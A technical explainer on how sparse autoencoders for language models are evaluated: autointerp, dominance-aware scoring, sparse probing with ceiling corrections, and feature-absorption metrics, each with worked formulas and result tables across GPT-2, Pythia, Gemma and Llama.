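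The four SAEs differ in more than the language model, so these scores don't show that GPT-2 has the better dictionary. The GPT-2 SAE appears to be OpenAI's TopK SAE, which matches it in width and site and has an L0 of 32. The 16k Gemma SAE has an L0 of 125 and half as many latents. Dividing L0 by width gives the average firing rate, which is about 0.1% of tokens for the GPT-2 SAE and 0.76% for the Gemma one. Gemma's latents therefore fire nearly eight times as often on average, which changes both the latents being described and the mix of sequences in the test.

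Model size doesn't explain the order either. Llama is the largest of the three models and comes second. On Gemma, switching from the 16k SAE to the 65k one raises the score by 0.019, two-thirds of the remaining gap to GPT-2. Even SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model score only slightly lower than SAEs trained on the same model after training.

Perhaps a small model's latents respond to simpler patterns, such as single words, which are easier to describe. That would fit OpenAI's 2023 finding that automatically generated explanations scored lower for neurons in larger models. But the autointerp score can't confirm this for SAEs, because correct predictions count the same for simple and complicated latents. Confirming it would require classifying the latents, for example by how many of them fire on only one word.

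Scores from different set-ups should also be compared with caution. The 16k Gemma SAE scored 0.820 in Chanin's full runs and 0.828 in the SAEBench team's published results, but 0.790 in the smaller runs with 200 latents that Chanin used for the shuffled and random versions. Chanin attributes the lower figure to the reduced configuration, but a smaller random sample would normally make an average noisier rather than lower it by 0.03. This SAE's score changed by as much as the gap between GPT-2 and the 65k Gemma SAE. A comparison should use the same number of latents, the same judge and the same test texts for every SAE.

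### Width, sparsity and architecture

Within one language model, wider and sparser SAEs tend to get better autointerp scores. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs scored better in all seven architectures.

Wider or sparser SAEs plausibly score higher because their latents are more specialised, and a description like "mentions of Lisbon" is easier to apply to new text than a loose theme. But part of the rise may come from how the test samples sequences. If L0 stays the same while width grows fourfold, the average latent fires a quarter as often, so fewer of the random sequences activate it. Scoring every latent on four sequences that activate it and ten known not to would remove this effect.

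Low L0 also worsens reconstruction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared SAEBench's autointerp scores with loss recovered for 246 SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation was −0.66 overall and −0.88 among SAEs with 4k latents, so in these narrow dictionaries the SAEs whose latents are easiest to describe are mostly the ones that lose the most information. Unless sparsity is matched, ranking architectures by autointerp can amount to ranking them from lowest to highest L0.

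The score also distinguishes poorly between SAE architectures. Karvonen and colleagues note the same problem in earlier comparisons. The Gated SAE paper found no statistically significant advantage in interpretability, and Anthropic found that most variants performed about equally well, though better than the standard ReLU SAE.

In Chanin's training runs on Gemma-2-2B, autointerp scores differed 1.8 times as much between the four SAEs (two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka) as they fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. For squared error, the ratio was 14.2. In a second experiment, with four closely related Matryoshka variants, the choice of variant accounted for 16% of the variation in autointerp scores, and the best variant was not the same for all three training seeds. The score rose steadily during training, so it reflects large changes in quality, but it is much less useful for choosing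 between two good architectures.

### Scoring the most active latents separately

Autointerp gives each sampled latent equal weight, although some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang measure this with what they call dominance, a latent's share of all the activation on a token:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6 on that token. A latent's mean dominance is its average dominance over tokens. In the median SAE studied, the ten most frequently firing latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a 65k SAE would probably miss most of its ten most frequently firing ones.

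Zhang and Wang think an SAE should provide a set of "atomic interpretable units" that researchers can use to explain a model's behavior. They derive five requirements from this purpose. Each latent should stand for one concept, no two latents should duplicate each other, the set should cover all the concepts, no latent should be dead, and few should be active at once. Autointerp mainly tests the first requirement, and they argue that it does so badly.

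Their main objection is that a latent with several unrelated meanings can still score well. If a latent fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, a description that mentions both would let the judge sort the sequences perfectly, and the latent would score the same as one that fires only on Socrates. The yes-or-no format also ignores how strongly a latent fires, and it fails for latents that fire almost everywhere, since there are hardly any inactive texts to test them on. Such latents are common. In the median ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal or Matryoshka SAE, the most frequent latent fired on about 99% of inputs or more.

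Their replacement, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts the latents by mean dominance, splits them into four equal groups and samples 20 from each. A language model, Mistral-7B, is told to describe each sampled latent in at most 15 words, based on its 20 strongest sequences. The same model then answers 20 questions per latent. Each question shows three texts, with high, medium and low activation, which the model must rank using only the description. The score is the share of questions where it gets the exact order right. Random guessing would score one in six, or 17%, which leaves a much wider usable range than SAEBench's test does.

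To check that DAME captures something new, Zhang and Wang made up 80 latents with known behavior. For each, they wrote a correct description and a second one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. The design nearly guarantees this result, because both descriptions predict firing on the same texts. It shows that DAME measures firing strength, not that a latent has only one meaning. The word limit is their main defense against descriptions that list several meanings, but it is weak because "Socrates or Los Angeles" takes only four words, and the actual descriptions averaged about 23 words despite the instruction.

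### What the dominance test found

Zhang and Wang assembled more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest, and the dominant latents scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1 points) SAEs, and was not significant for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Many of the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. The median Gated SAE had 1,383 active latents per token, which is more than the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

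The results by language model, in percent of questions ranked correctly, include both GPT-2 small and SAEBench's matched suite:

| Language model | SAEs | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | All four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Newly trained | 65.3 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-2 small | Hosted by Bloom | 66.5 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| OPT-125M | Newly trained | 44.0 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
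| Pythia-160M | SAEBench suite | 61.3 | 67.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAEBench suite | 60.7 | 63.5 | 62.8 |

In the SAEBench suite, the smaller model scores about three points higher. This is better evidence than the comparison of four published SAEs because the suite is matched, although L0 values and layer depths still differ between its two halves. The other rows are evidence against a general rule that small models' latents are easier to describe. Meta's OPT-125M is about the size of GPT-2 small and had SAEs trained with the same recipe, yet it scores 20 points lower. The scores of the two collections on GPT-2 small also differ by more than those of Pythia and Gemma.

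One of the GPT-2 rows may also be based on an error. Zhang and Wang list the Bloom-hosted SAEs as ReLU SAEs and report around 200 active latents for several of them. The SAEs' names suggest that they come from OpenAI's release, which uses TopK with an L0 of 32. If the evaluation code applied a plain ReLU to TopK weights, it counted latents as active that TopK would have set to zero, and the scores don't describe the SAEs as OpenAI trained them.

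The gap between dominant and other latents is more robust than the absolute scores, but its size depends heavily on the language models used for the test. Zhang and Wang tested six SAEs, combining two models for writing descriptions with two for judging. The average gap was always in the same direction but ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. It remained when they used longer descriptions and when they compared latents that fire equally often. They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, which removed the need for a language model as judge. In 71 of these SAEs, the dominant latents were significantly less tied to a single concept than the others.

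The evaluation also found redundant latents, which autointerp cannot detect because it scores latents one at a time. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average live latent.

In a 65k TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. Each could be described in a few words. Yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word, "aim", in most prompts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, meaning that the SAE has split what may be one component of the model into several latents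 that fire in different contexts.

Their main evaluation covers models from about 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. For larger models, they repeated only the description test, using published SAEs, and counted how many of these SAEs had lower scores for their dominant latents.

| Language model | SAEs with lower scores for dominant latents |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% |
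| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.7% |

Zhang and Wang present this as evidence that the problem also occurs in larger models, but say it doesn't establish a trend with size. The Qwen3 figures give little support for the problem occurring in larger models. About half the SAEs would show a lower score by chance even if dominance made no difference, and the share is no higher than half for any of the three Qwen3 models. Gemma-2-9B fits the pattern, but its SAEs use JumpReLU, for which the main evaluation found no significant gap. The finding that dominant latents are harder to describe therefore has good support on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, mixed support on GPT-2 small, and so far little support on models above 10 billion parameters.

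## Scoring whether single latents match labelled concepts

Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a handful, is enough to detect a concept that people have already labelled, such as "this text is in French", whereas autointerp starts from a latent and generates a description of it. The sparse probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only those latents, so it depends on how well the language model represents the concept as well as on the SAE.

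### From labelled texts to an accuracy

Karvonen and colleagues treat each concept as a yes-or-no question, with 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing. The software then does the following:

1. It runs each text, cut to 128 tokens, through the language model and encodes the activations with the SAE.
2. It averages each latent's activation over the text's tokens, so that every text becomes one list of averages.
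3. It keeps the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
4. It trains a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of the k averages into a probability.
5. It measures the classifier's accuracy on the test texts.

The difference in step 3 is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\bar z_i(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\bar z_i(x)$$

where $P$ is the set of texts with the concept, $N$ the set without it, and $\bar z_i(x)$ the average activation of latent $i$ on text $x$. SAEBench uses k = 1, 2 and 5. Its main results use k = 1, where the classifier amounts to a cut-off on a single latent.

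The 35 tasks come from five datasets. They cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, programming languages in GitHub code, and topics in AG News articles.

Step 3 is quick, but it can miss the best latent because it favors latents with large activations. Suppose latent A averages 10 on 60% of French texts and 20% of other texts, and zero on the rest. Latent B averages 1 on every French text and zero on all others. The difference in mean activation between French and other texts is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the software picks A. With equal numbers of French and other texts, A gives an accuracy of 0.70, but B would have given 1.00. The score at k = 1 is therefore the accuracy of a good candidate, but not necessarily the best latent in the dictionary.

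Like autointerp, sparse probing doesn't use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the 16k Gemma SAE's decoder directions, its accuracy with five latents only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. The version with random weights reached 0.744. Among 16,384 random directions, a few will separate almost any two groups of texts to some extent, so an accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8 is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concept.

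The score tends to rise with SAE quality, at least on artificial data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations built from known directions and compared each SAE's probing score with how closely it had recovered those directions. For concepts matching a single direction, the rank correlation was 0.70 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 4. At k = 16 nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although some had recovered the directions much better than others, so a small k is better for telling good SAEs apart.

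### What sae-probes changes

The 113 datasets in sae-probes come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025). They range from easy tasks, such as spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page.

The classifier also changes. It has an L1 penalty on its weights, and the software chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation, so the result depends less on a setting someone fixed in advance. Having more datasets also makes the average depend less on which concepts are in the test.

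Evaluations also differ in which tokens they use. Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token of each text, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes doing the same in its 113-task evaluation of Gemma-2-2B. A latent for nursing may fire on the word "nurse" but not on the final full stop. Averaging over tokens captures that activation, while a last-token probe depends on what the model has carried forward to the end.

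Whether probes use averaged activations or only the last token can matter more for some models than others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with one recipe on several models and probed them on four text-classification datasets. When the probes used 20 latents, switching from averaged activations to the last token lowered accuracy by 17.7 points on Pythia-160M, 11.7 on GPT-2 small, 9.0 on Gemma-2-2B and 8.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the averaged version used at most 64 tokens and the last-token version used texts of up to 128.

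The smaller models lose more, but part of Pythia's loss comes from its SAEs. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations after removing their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In many models, a few very large activations dominate this direction. With these SAEs, Pythia's last-token accuracy rose from 55.9% to 61.8%, while GPT-2's barely changed.

The PyPI page for the *sae probes* package describes three data settings: normal, scarce and imbalanced. The normal setting is standard for scoring SAEs. The package can also train probes directly on the model's activations, which gives the probe ceiling for the same tasks.

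### Scores at one latent

Chanin ran both versions five times on each of the four published SAEs. These are the mean accuracies at k = 1:

| Language model | Latents | sae-probes | Original sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32k | 0.690 | 0.700 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16k | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65k | 0.763 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32k | 0.742 | 0.782 |

GPT-2 small comes last in both columns, but the two versions rank the larger models differently. Both Gemma SAEs score higher than Llama's on sae-probes but lower on the original test. The gaps are at least six times the spread between repeated runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain them. The versions differ in their tasks, their classifiers and the tokens they use, and Chanin didn't test these changes separately. The choice of k also matters, since Llama's lead over the 16k Gemma SAE on the original test disappears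 at k = 5, with scores of 0.869 and 0.871.

The two Gemma SAEs tie on sae-probes but differ by 0.034 on the original test. Both use the same language model, layer and architecture, so changing only the tasks and the probing method can change whether width seems to matter. For Pythia-160M, which Chanin did not test, several SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* score between 0.68 and 0.73 at k = 1, close to GPT-2 small on the original test.

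As with autointerp, the 16k Gemma SAE's sae-probes score differs between Chanin's main comparison, where its accuracy at k = 5 is 0.806, and the test with shuffled and random weights, where it is 0.881. Chanin's list of reduced settings does not include sae-probes, so the difference of 0.075 is unexplained. It is nearly as large as the gap of 0.082 between GPT-2 small and this SAE.

### Correcting for what the model knows

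A low score can mean that the SAE has spread a concept over many latents or that the language model barely represents the concept. If a model's activations hardly distinguish surgeons from psychologists, no SAE trained on those activations can have an accurate latent for surgeons. Raw accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes, but there are two simple ways to separate them.

One is to subtract the accuracy of k raw channels, meaning individual numbers in the residual stream that go through the same averaging, selection and classifier:

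$$G_k = A_{\text{SAE},k} - A_{\text{raw},k}$$

The other divides the SAE's gain over chance by the gain of a probe that reads the full activations:

$$R_k = \frac{A_{\text{SAE},k} - c}{A_{\text{full}} - c}$$

Here $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. $G_k$ measures how much the SAE improves on the model's own coordinates. $R_k$ measures how much of the information available to a simple classifier is in $k$ of the SAE's latents.

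The following figures are invented to show how either correction can reverse the order of two models:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one latent | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy with one raw channel | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Probe ceiling | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| $G_1$ | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| $R_1$, with chance at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The large model has the higher raw score, but the small model's SAE does better after either correction. The two corrections can disagree. If one raw channel in the small model scored 0.65, the small model's $G_1$ would fall to 0.09, below the large model's, while its $R_1$ would stay at 0.75.

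Karvonen and colleagues report a raw-channel accuracy of 0.65 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If that figure refers to k = 1, as their main probing results do, $G_1$ on the original test is 0.106 for the 16k Gemma SAE and 0.072 for the 65k one. GPT-2 small's SAE scores 0.700, so its $G_1$ would be higher than the 16k Gemma SAE's if one raw GPT-2 channel scored below 0.594. Chanin's results don't include that raw-channel score, so GPT-2's last place in the table may be due more to the model than to its SAE. Subtracting 0.65 from the sae-probes scores would not be valid, because they come from different tasks.

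Both corrections have weaknesses. The raw-channel baseline is the best of 2,304 channels on Gemma, whereas a 16k SAE has seven times as many latents to choose from, and the best of a larger pool tends to score higher even when the candidates are random. An SAE of the same width with random weights would be a fairer baseline. The ceiling reflects more than what a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes reached 84% on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B, compared with 94% after training.

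Neither correction changes the order of SAEs on the same language model, because each subtracts the same number from every score or divides every gain by the same number. The size of the gaps is another matter. Rearranging the second formula gives the gap between SAEs $a$ and $b$:

$$A_a - A_b = (A_{\text{full}} - c)(R_a - R_b)$$

If the ceiling is 0.70 and chance is 0.5, a difference of 0.10 in $R$ becomes a difference of only 0.02 in accuracy. With a ceiling of 0.95, it becomes 0.045. Two training methods can therefore look nearly tied in accuracy on a small model because the model represents the concept weakly.

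### The ceiling correction with real figures

Delisle and Tan's experiments provide everything needed for the second correction. Each SAE has four latents per activation dimension, with about 64 active per token, and is trained on activations from the middle of its model. Delisle and Tan picked latents by how much information each latent's firing gives about the class, which avoids the bias toward large activations in SAEBench's method.

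Two of the four datasets have more than two classes, so chance is below 50% and the accuracies aren't comparable with Chanin's. A classifier that uses only the first principal component gets 38% to 40%, about the accuracy of guessing on this mix of tasks. The last two columns use 38% as the floor.

| Language model | One latent, % | 20 latents, % | Probe ceiling, % | $R_1$ | $R_{20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
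| GPT-2 small | 59.1 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 79.2 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 86.4 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 86.4 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

With 20 latents, the larger models' raw scores are four to seven points higher. After correction, all five SAEs capture between 86% and 89% of the available gain. Most of the raw difference therefore comes from the language models' activations, and the SAEs are about equally good at concentrating the information those activations contain.

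With one latent, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B tie on raw accuracy, and the correction puts GPT-2 ahead. This lead is uncertain because in the SAEs trained without the first principal component, $R_1$ is 0.44 for GPT-2 and 0.43 for Gemma-2-2B. A single latent can't sort news articles into four topics, however well it matches one of them, so $R_1$ is too low for all five dictionaries. The SAEs were trained on only 5 million distinct tokens, a hundredth of the number used in SAEBench, and training on more data might change the figures.

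In the same experiments, probing largely misses a defect in SAEs trained on models with a dominant first component. Most of the 50 latents with the largest effect on predictions do not reappear when Delisle and Tan retrain the SAE from another random start. When they remove that component, most of these latents do reappear, but probing accuracy with 20 averaged latents changes by less than one point on every model tested.

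### The raw-channel baseline when the model changes

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the raw-channel baseline to Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They retrained each model for five generations on text produced by the previous generation, alongside a control trained on the same amount of real text. For the baseline, they apply the same averaging, selection and classifier to the residual-stream channels at the SAE's layer as to the latents. They can therefore compare one latent with one channel and repeat the comparison as the model changes.

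The paper defines this baseline but doesn't report its accuracy on either model. It reports results only as differences between the self-trained models and the controls, so it gives no Pythia figure to compare with Gemma's 0.65. Running the baseline takes little compute, because it needs no SAE and can reuse the activations already stored for the probing test.

Gupte and colleagues also distinguish lost information from scattered information by comparing probes on the top few latents with probes on all of them. When they adapted the original Pythia-160M SAE to each generation, reconstruction mostly recovered. Probes on all latents performed about as well as in the control, so the information was still there. It was less concentrated, however, because probes on one, two or five latents still performed worse than in the control, with the largest loss for one latent.

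They show with a simplified linear autoencoder why good reconstruction doesn't prevent this. Let $W$ be a decoder with perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $Q$ be any rotation. The rotated decoder $WQ$ reconstructs every activation exactly as before, because

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

The latents change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. If only the first of two latents encoded a concept, rotating them by 45 degrees spreads the concept over both. A probe on both latents can undo the rotation, but a probe on one gets the concept mixed with whatever the second latent originally encoded.

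On Gemma-2-2B, the clearest probing loss was at layer 12, and adapting the SAE recovered most of it. This may not be an effect of model size. Gupte and colleagues trained Gemma in a lower-precision number format, which they warn can round small updates to zero, so the model may have changed less than intended. They also trained only one series of each kind per model.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

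An SAE with a high probing score may not be the best tool for detecting a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. They started with five ordinary methods that read the full activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and for each dataset chose the one that did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether results on fresh test data improved.

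The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a few meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

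This is strong evidence against using these SAEs as general-purpose classifiers, because the comparison covers many datasets and selects the SAE probe whenever it does better on validation data. It is weaker evidence on whether single latents match concepts, because the SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, and a latent can match a concept well yet perform worse than a classifier that uses the whole activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while width mattered little.

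One practical advantage of SAE probes was that people can read their inputs. For the "living room" task, a language model ranked eight selected latents by their descriptions. It put "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for objects related to scientific experiments last. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on the altered test texts by 0.024. Kantamneni and colleagues eventually matched most such uses with ordinary probes, but they say in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that existing SAE tools made it considerably easier to find misleading cues and faulty datasets.

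## Scoring feature absorption

A latent can do well in sparse probing and still miss some cases of its concept for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. Such a gap barely lowers a classifier's accuracy, but it matters when the latent must catch every case, such as when monitoring a model for deception. The absorption score measures the extent to which more specific latents represent a concept in place of its general latent.

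### How "short" loses its S

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a clear case of absorption in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, which combines the share of S tokens it fires on with the share of its firings that are on S tokens. Yet it doesn't fire on "short", although the language model can identify that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

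Latent 1085 represents the starting letter as well as the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model became much less likely to answer that "short" starts with S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

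### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $f_1$ represents "starts with S" and $f_2$ represents the word "short". If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for "short" is $f_1+f_2$ and the activation for any other S word is $f_1$. An SAE with one clean latent per direction must activate both latents, each at strength 1, to represent "short".

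Chanin and colleagues compare this with SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | $f_1-\delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "Short" latent | $f_2$ | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

On "short", the S latent fires at $(f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot(f_1+f_2)=1-\delta$ and the "short" latent fires at 1. The reconstruction is

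$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to avoid absorption. The L1 penalty gives a reason to prefer it. If "short" makes up a share $p_{\text{short}}$ of tokens and other S words a share $p_{\text{other}}$, the average sum of the two activations is

$$p_{\text{short}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{other}}$$

The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta=1$ the S latent is silent on "short", and one latent does the work of two.

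In this calculation, the "short" latent's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, but many SAEs fix its length at 1. The latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, so the sum on "short" is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum still falls as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to about 1.41.

To test whether training finds the absorbing solution, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features fired independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, did the same on a similar dataset. It has a limited number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them to represent something else, which improves reconstruction.

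Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It stopped firing only when the general feature was weaker than usual. Some absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, with the general latent firing at 0.67 when both features were present.

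A concept can be divided between several latents without absorption. In one layer 0 SAE, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and together they cover the letter. This is feature splitting, and a measure of absorption must not penalize it.

### The original measure

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They took activations at the new word's position and looked for words that the probe correctly identified as starting with S but that activated none of the main S latents. For each such word, they estimated how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.

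They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and led the next latent by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The measure works only in the early and middle layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention moves information about the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word's position has little effect on the answer, whichever latent encodes the letter. A late-layer SAE could therefore have an absorption rate of zero despite severe absorption, so Chanin and colleagues restricted the measure to layers 0 to 17.

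They also consider their rate an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed letter.

### SAEBench's measure

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation test with a comparison of directions, which works at every layer. Their software does the following:

1. It takes the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing.
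2. For each letter, it trains a logistic probe on the residual stream. The probe's direction $p$, scaled to length 1, stands for the letter.
3. It finds the latent that best identifies the letter by sparse probing. It adds another main latent if that raises F1 by more than 0.03, trying up to ten latents in all.
4. On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, it measures how much of direction $p$ comes from the main latents and how much from other latents.

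The measure accounts for feature splitting in step 3. Adding the second "L" latent raised F1 by about 0.08, whereas adding a latent for a letter that hadn't split raised it by less than 0.01.

A latent with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\,d_i\cdot p$. Write $M$ for the total from the main latents, $A$ for the total from the absorbing latents and $T=x\cdot p$ for the amount in the model's own activation. If $M<T$ and the absorbing latents contribute a large enough share of $T$, the token's score is

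$$\text{absorption score}=\frac{A}{A+M}$$

A token that doesn't qualify as absorption scores 0. Suppose that on one token the main latents contribute 6, the absorbing latents contribute 2 and the model's own projection is 10. The main latents fall short of 10, so the token qualifies, and its score is $2/(2+6)=0.25$. The remaining 2 of the model's projection is reconstruction error and doesn't affect the score. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If there were 20 such tokens and only this one had absorption, the average would be 0.0125.

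In the published settings, the minimum share for absorbing latents is zero, their minimum cosine similarity with the probe is −1, and their number is unlimited. Every active latent outside the main set that points even slightly toward the letter therefore counts as absorbing. If the main latents are inactive and a few others contribute 0.3 out of a possible 10, the token scores $0.3/0.3=1$, the maximum. The same happens if the SAE never learned a general S latent. A high score can mean that a specific latent has absorbed the concept, that the concept is spread across several latents, or that it is missing.

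The projections are also weaker evidence than ablation. They show that a latent adds the letter's direction to the reconstruction, but not that the model uses that direction to spell.

The score as defined is better when lower, but Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the score so that higher is better on all their charts. The token above would appear as 0.75. Captions can be wrong about which version a paper uses, so it's worth checking. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes higher absorption scores as better, although its tables contain the raw scores.

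### What ties the score to the language model

An SAE's absorption score depends partly on the language model, because the test counts only tokens whose first letter the probe classifies correctly. A model with weak spelling knowledge therefore gets a smaller and probably easier test set, which can raise or lower the score. Suppose two SAEs behave identically, with an average score of 0.12 on 600 common words and 0.02 on 400 rare ones. If one model's probe classifies all 1,000 words correctly and the other's classifies only the common words correctly, their SAEs score 0.08 and 0.12 respectively.

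The models also differ in vocabulary size. GPT-2 and Pythia have about 50,000 tokens each, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000. A larger vocabulary contains more rare and foreign words, and the average weights every token equally, however often it occurs in text. Gemma 2's average therefore covers many words that GPT-2 would split into several tokens.

Activation size may also matter because the settings are permissive. In an activation of $d$ numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the probe. That is 0.036 for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M but 0.021 for Gemma-2-2B. Chance overlaps should therefore contribute more to $A$ on the smaller models. On GPT-2 small, a typical chance overlap would exceed the original measure's threshold of 0.025.

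Karvonen and colleagues consider the absorption test inapplicable to randomly initialized models, which can't identify first letters reliably enough. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) exclude Pythia-70M, citing a SAEBench warning that the evaluation is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters. This size limit applies to the evaluation, not to absorption itself. Chanin and colleagues used the original measure to detect absorption in SAEs they trained on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

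### Scores across the layers of Gemma-2-2B

Gupte and colleagues test how pruning half of a language model's weights affects existing SAEs. The baseline scores cover SAEs at all 26 layers of the intact Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average absorption fraction, which corresponds to the formula above, and a separate score for full absorption. Lower is better for both.

| Layer | Fraction | Full | Layer | Fraction | Full |
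|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 13 | 0.134 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 14 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 15 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 16 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.039 | 17 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 18 | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 19 | 0.082 | 0.094 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 20 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 21 | 0.128 | 0.141 |
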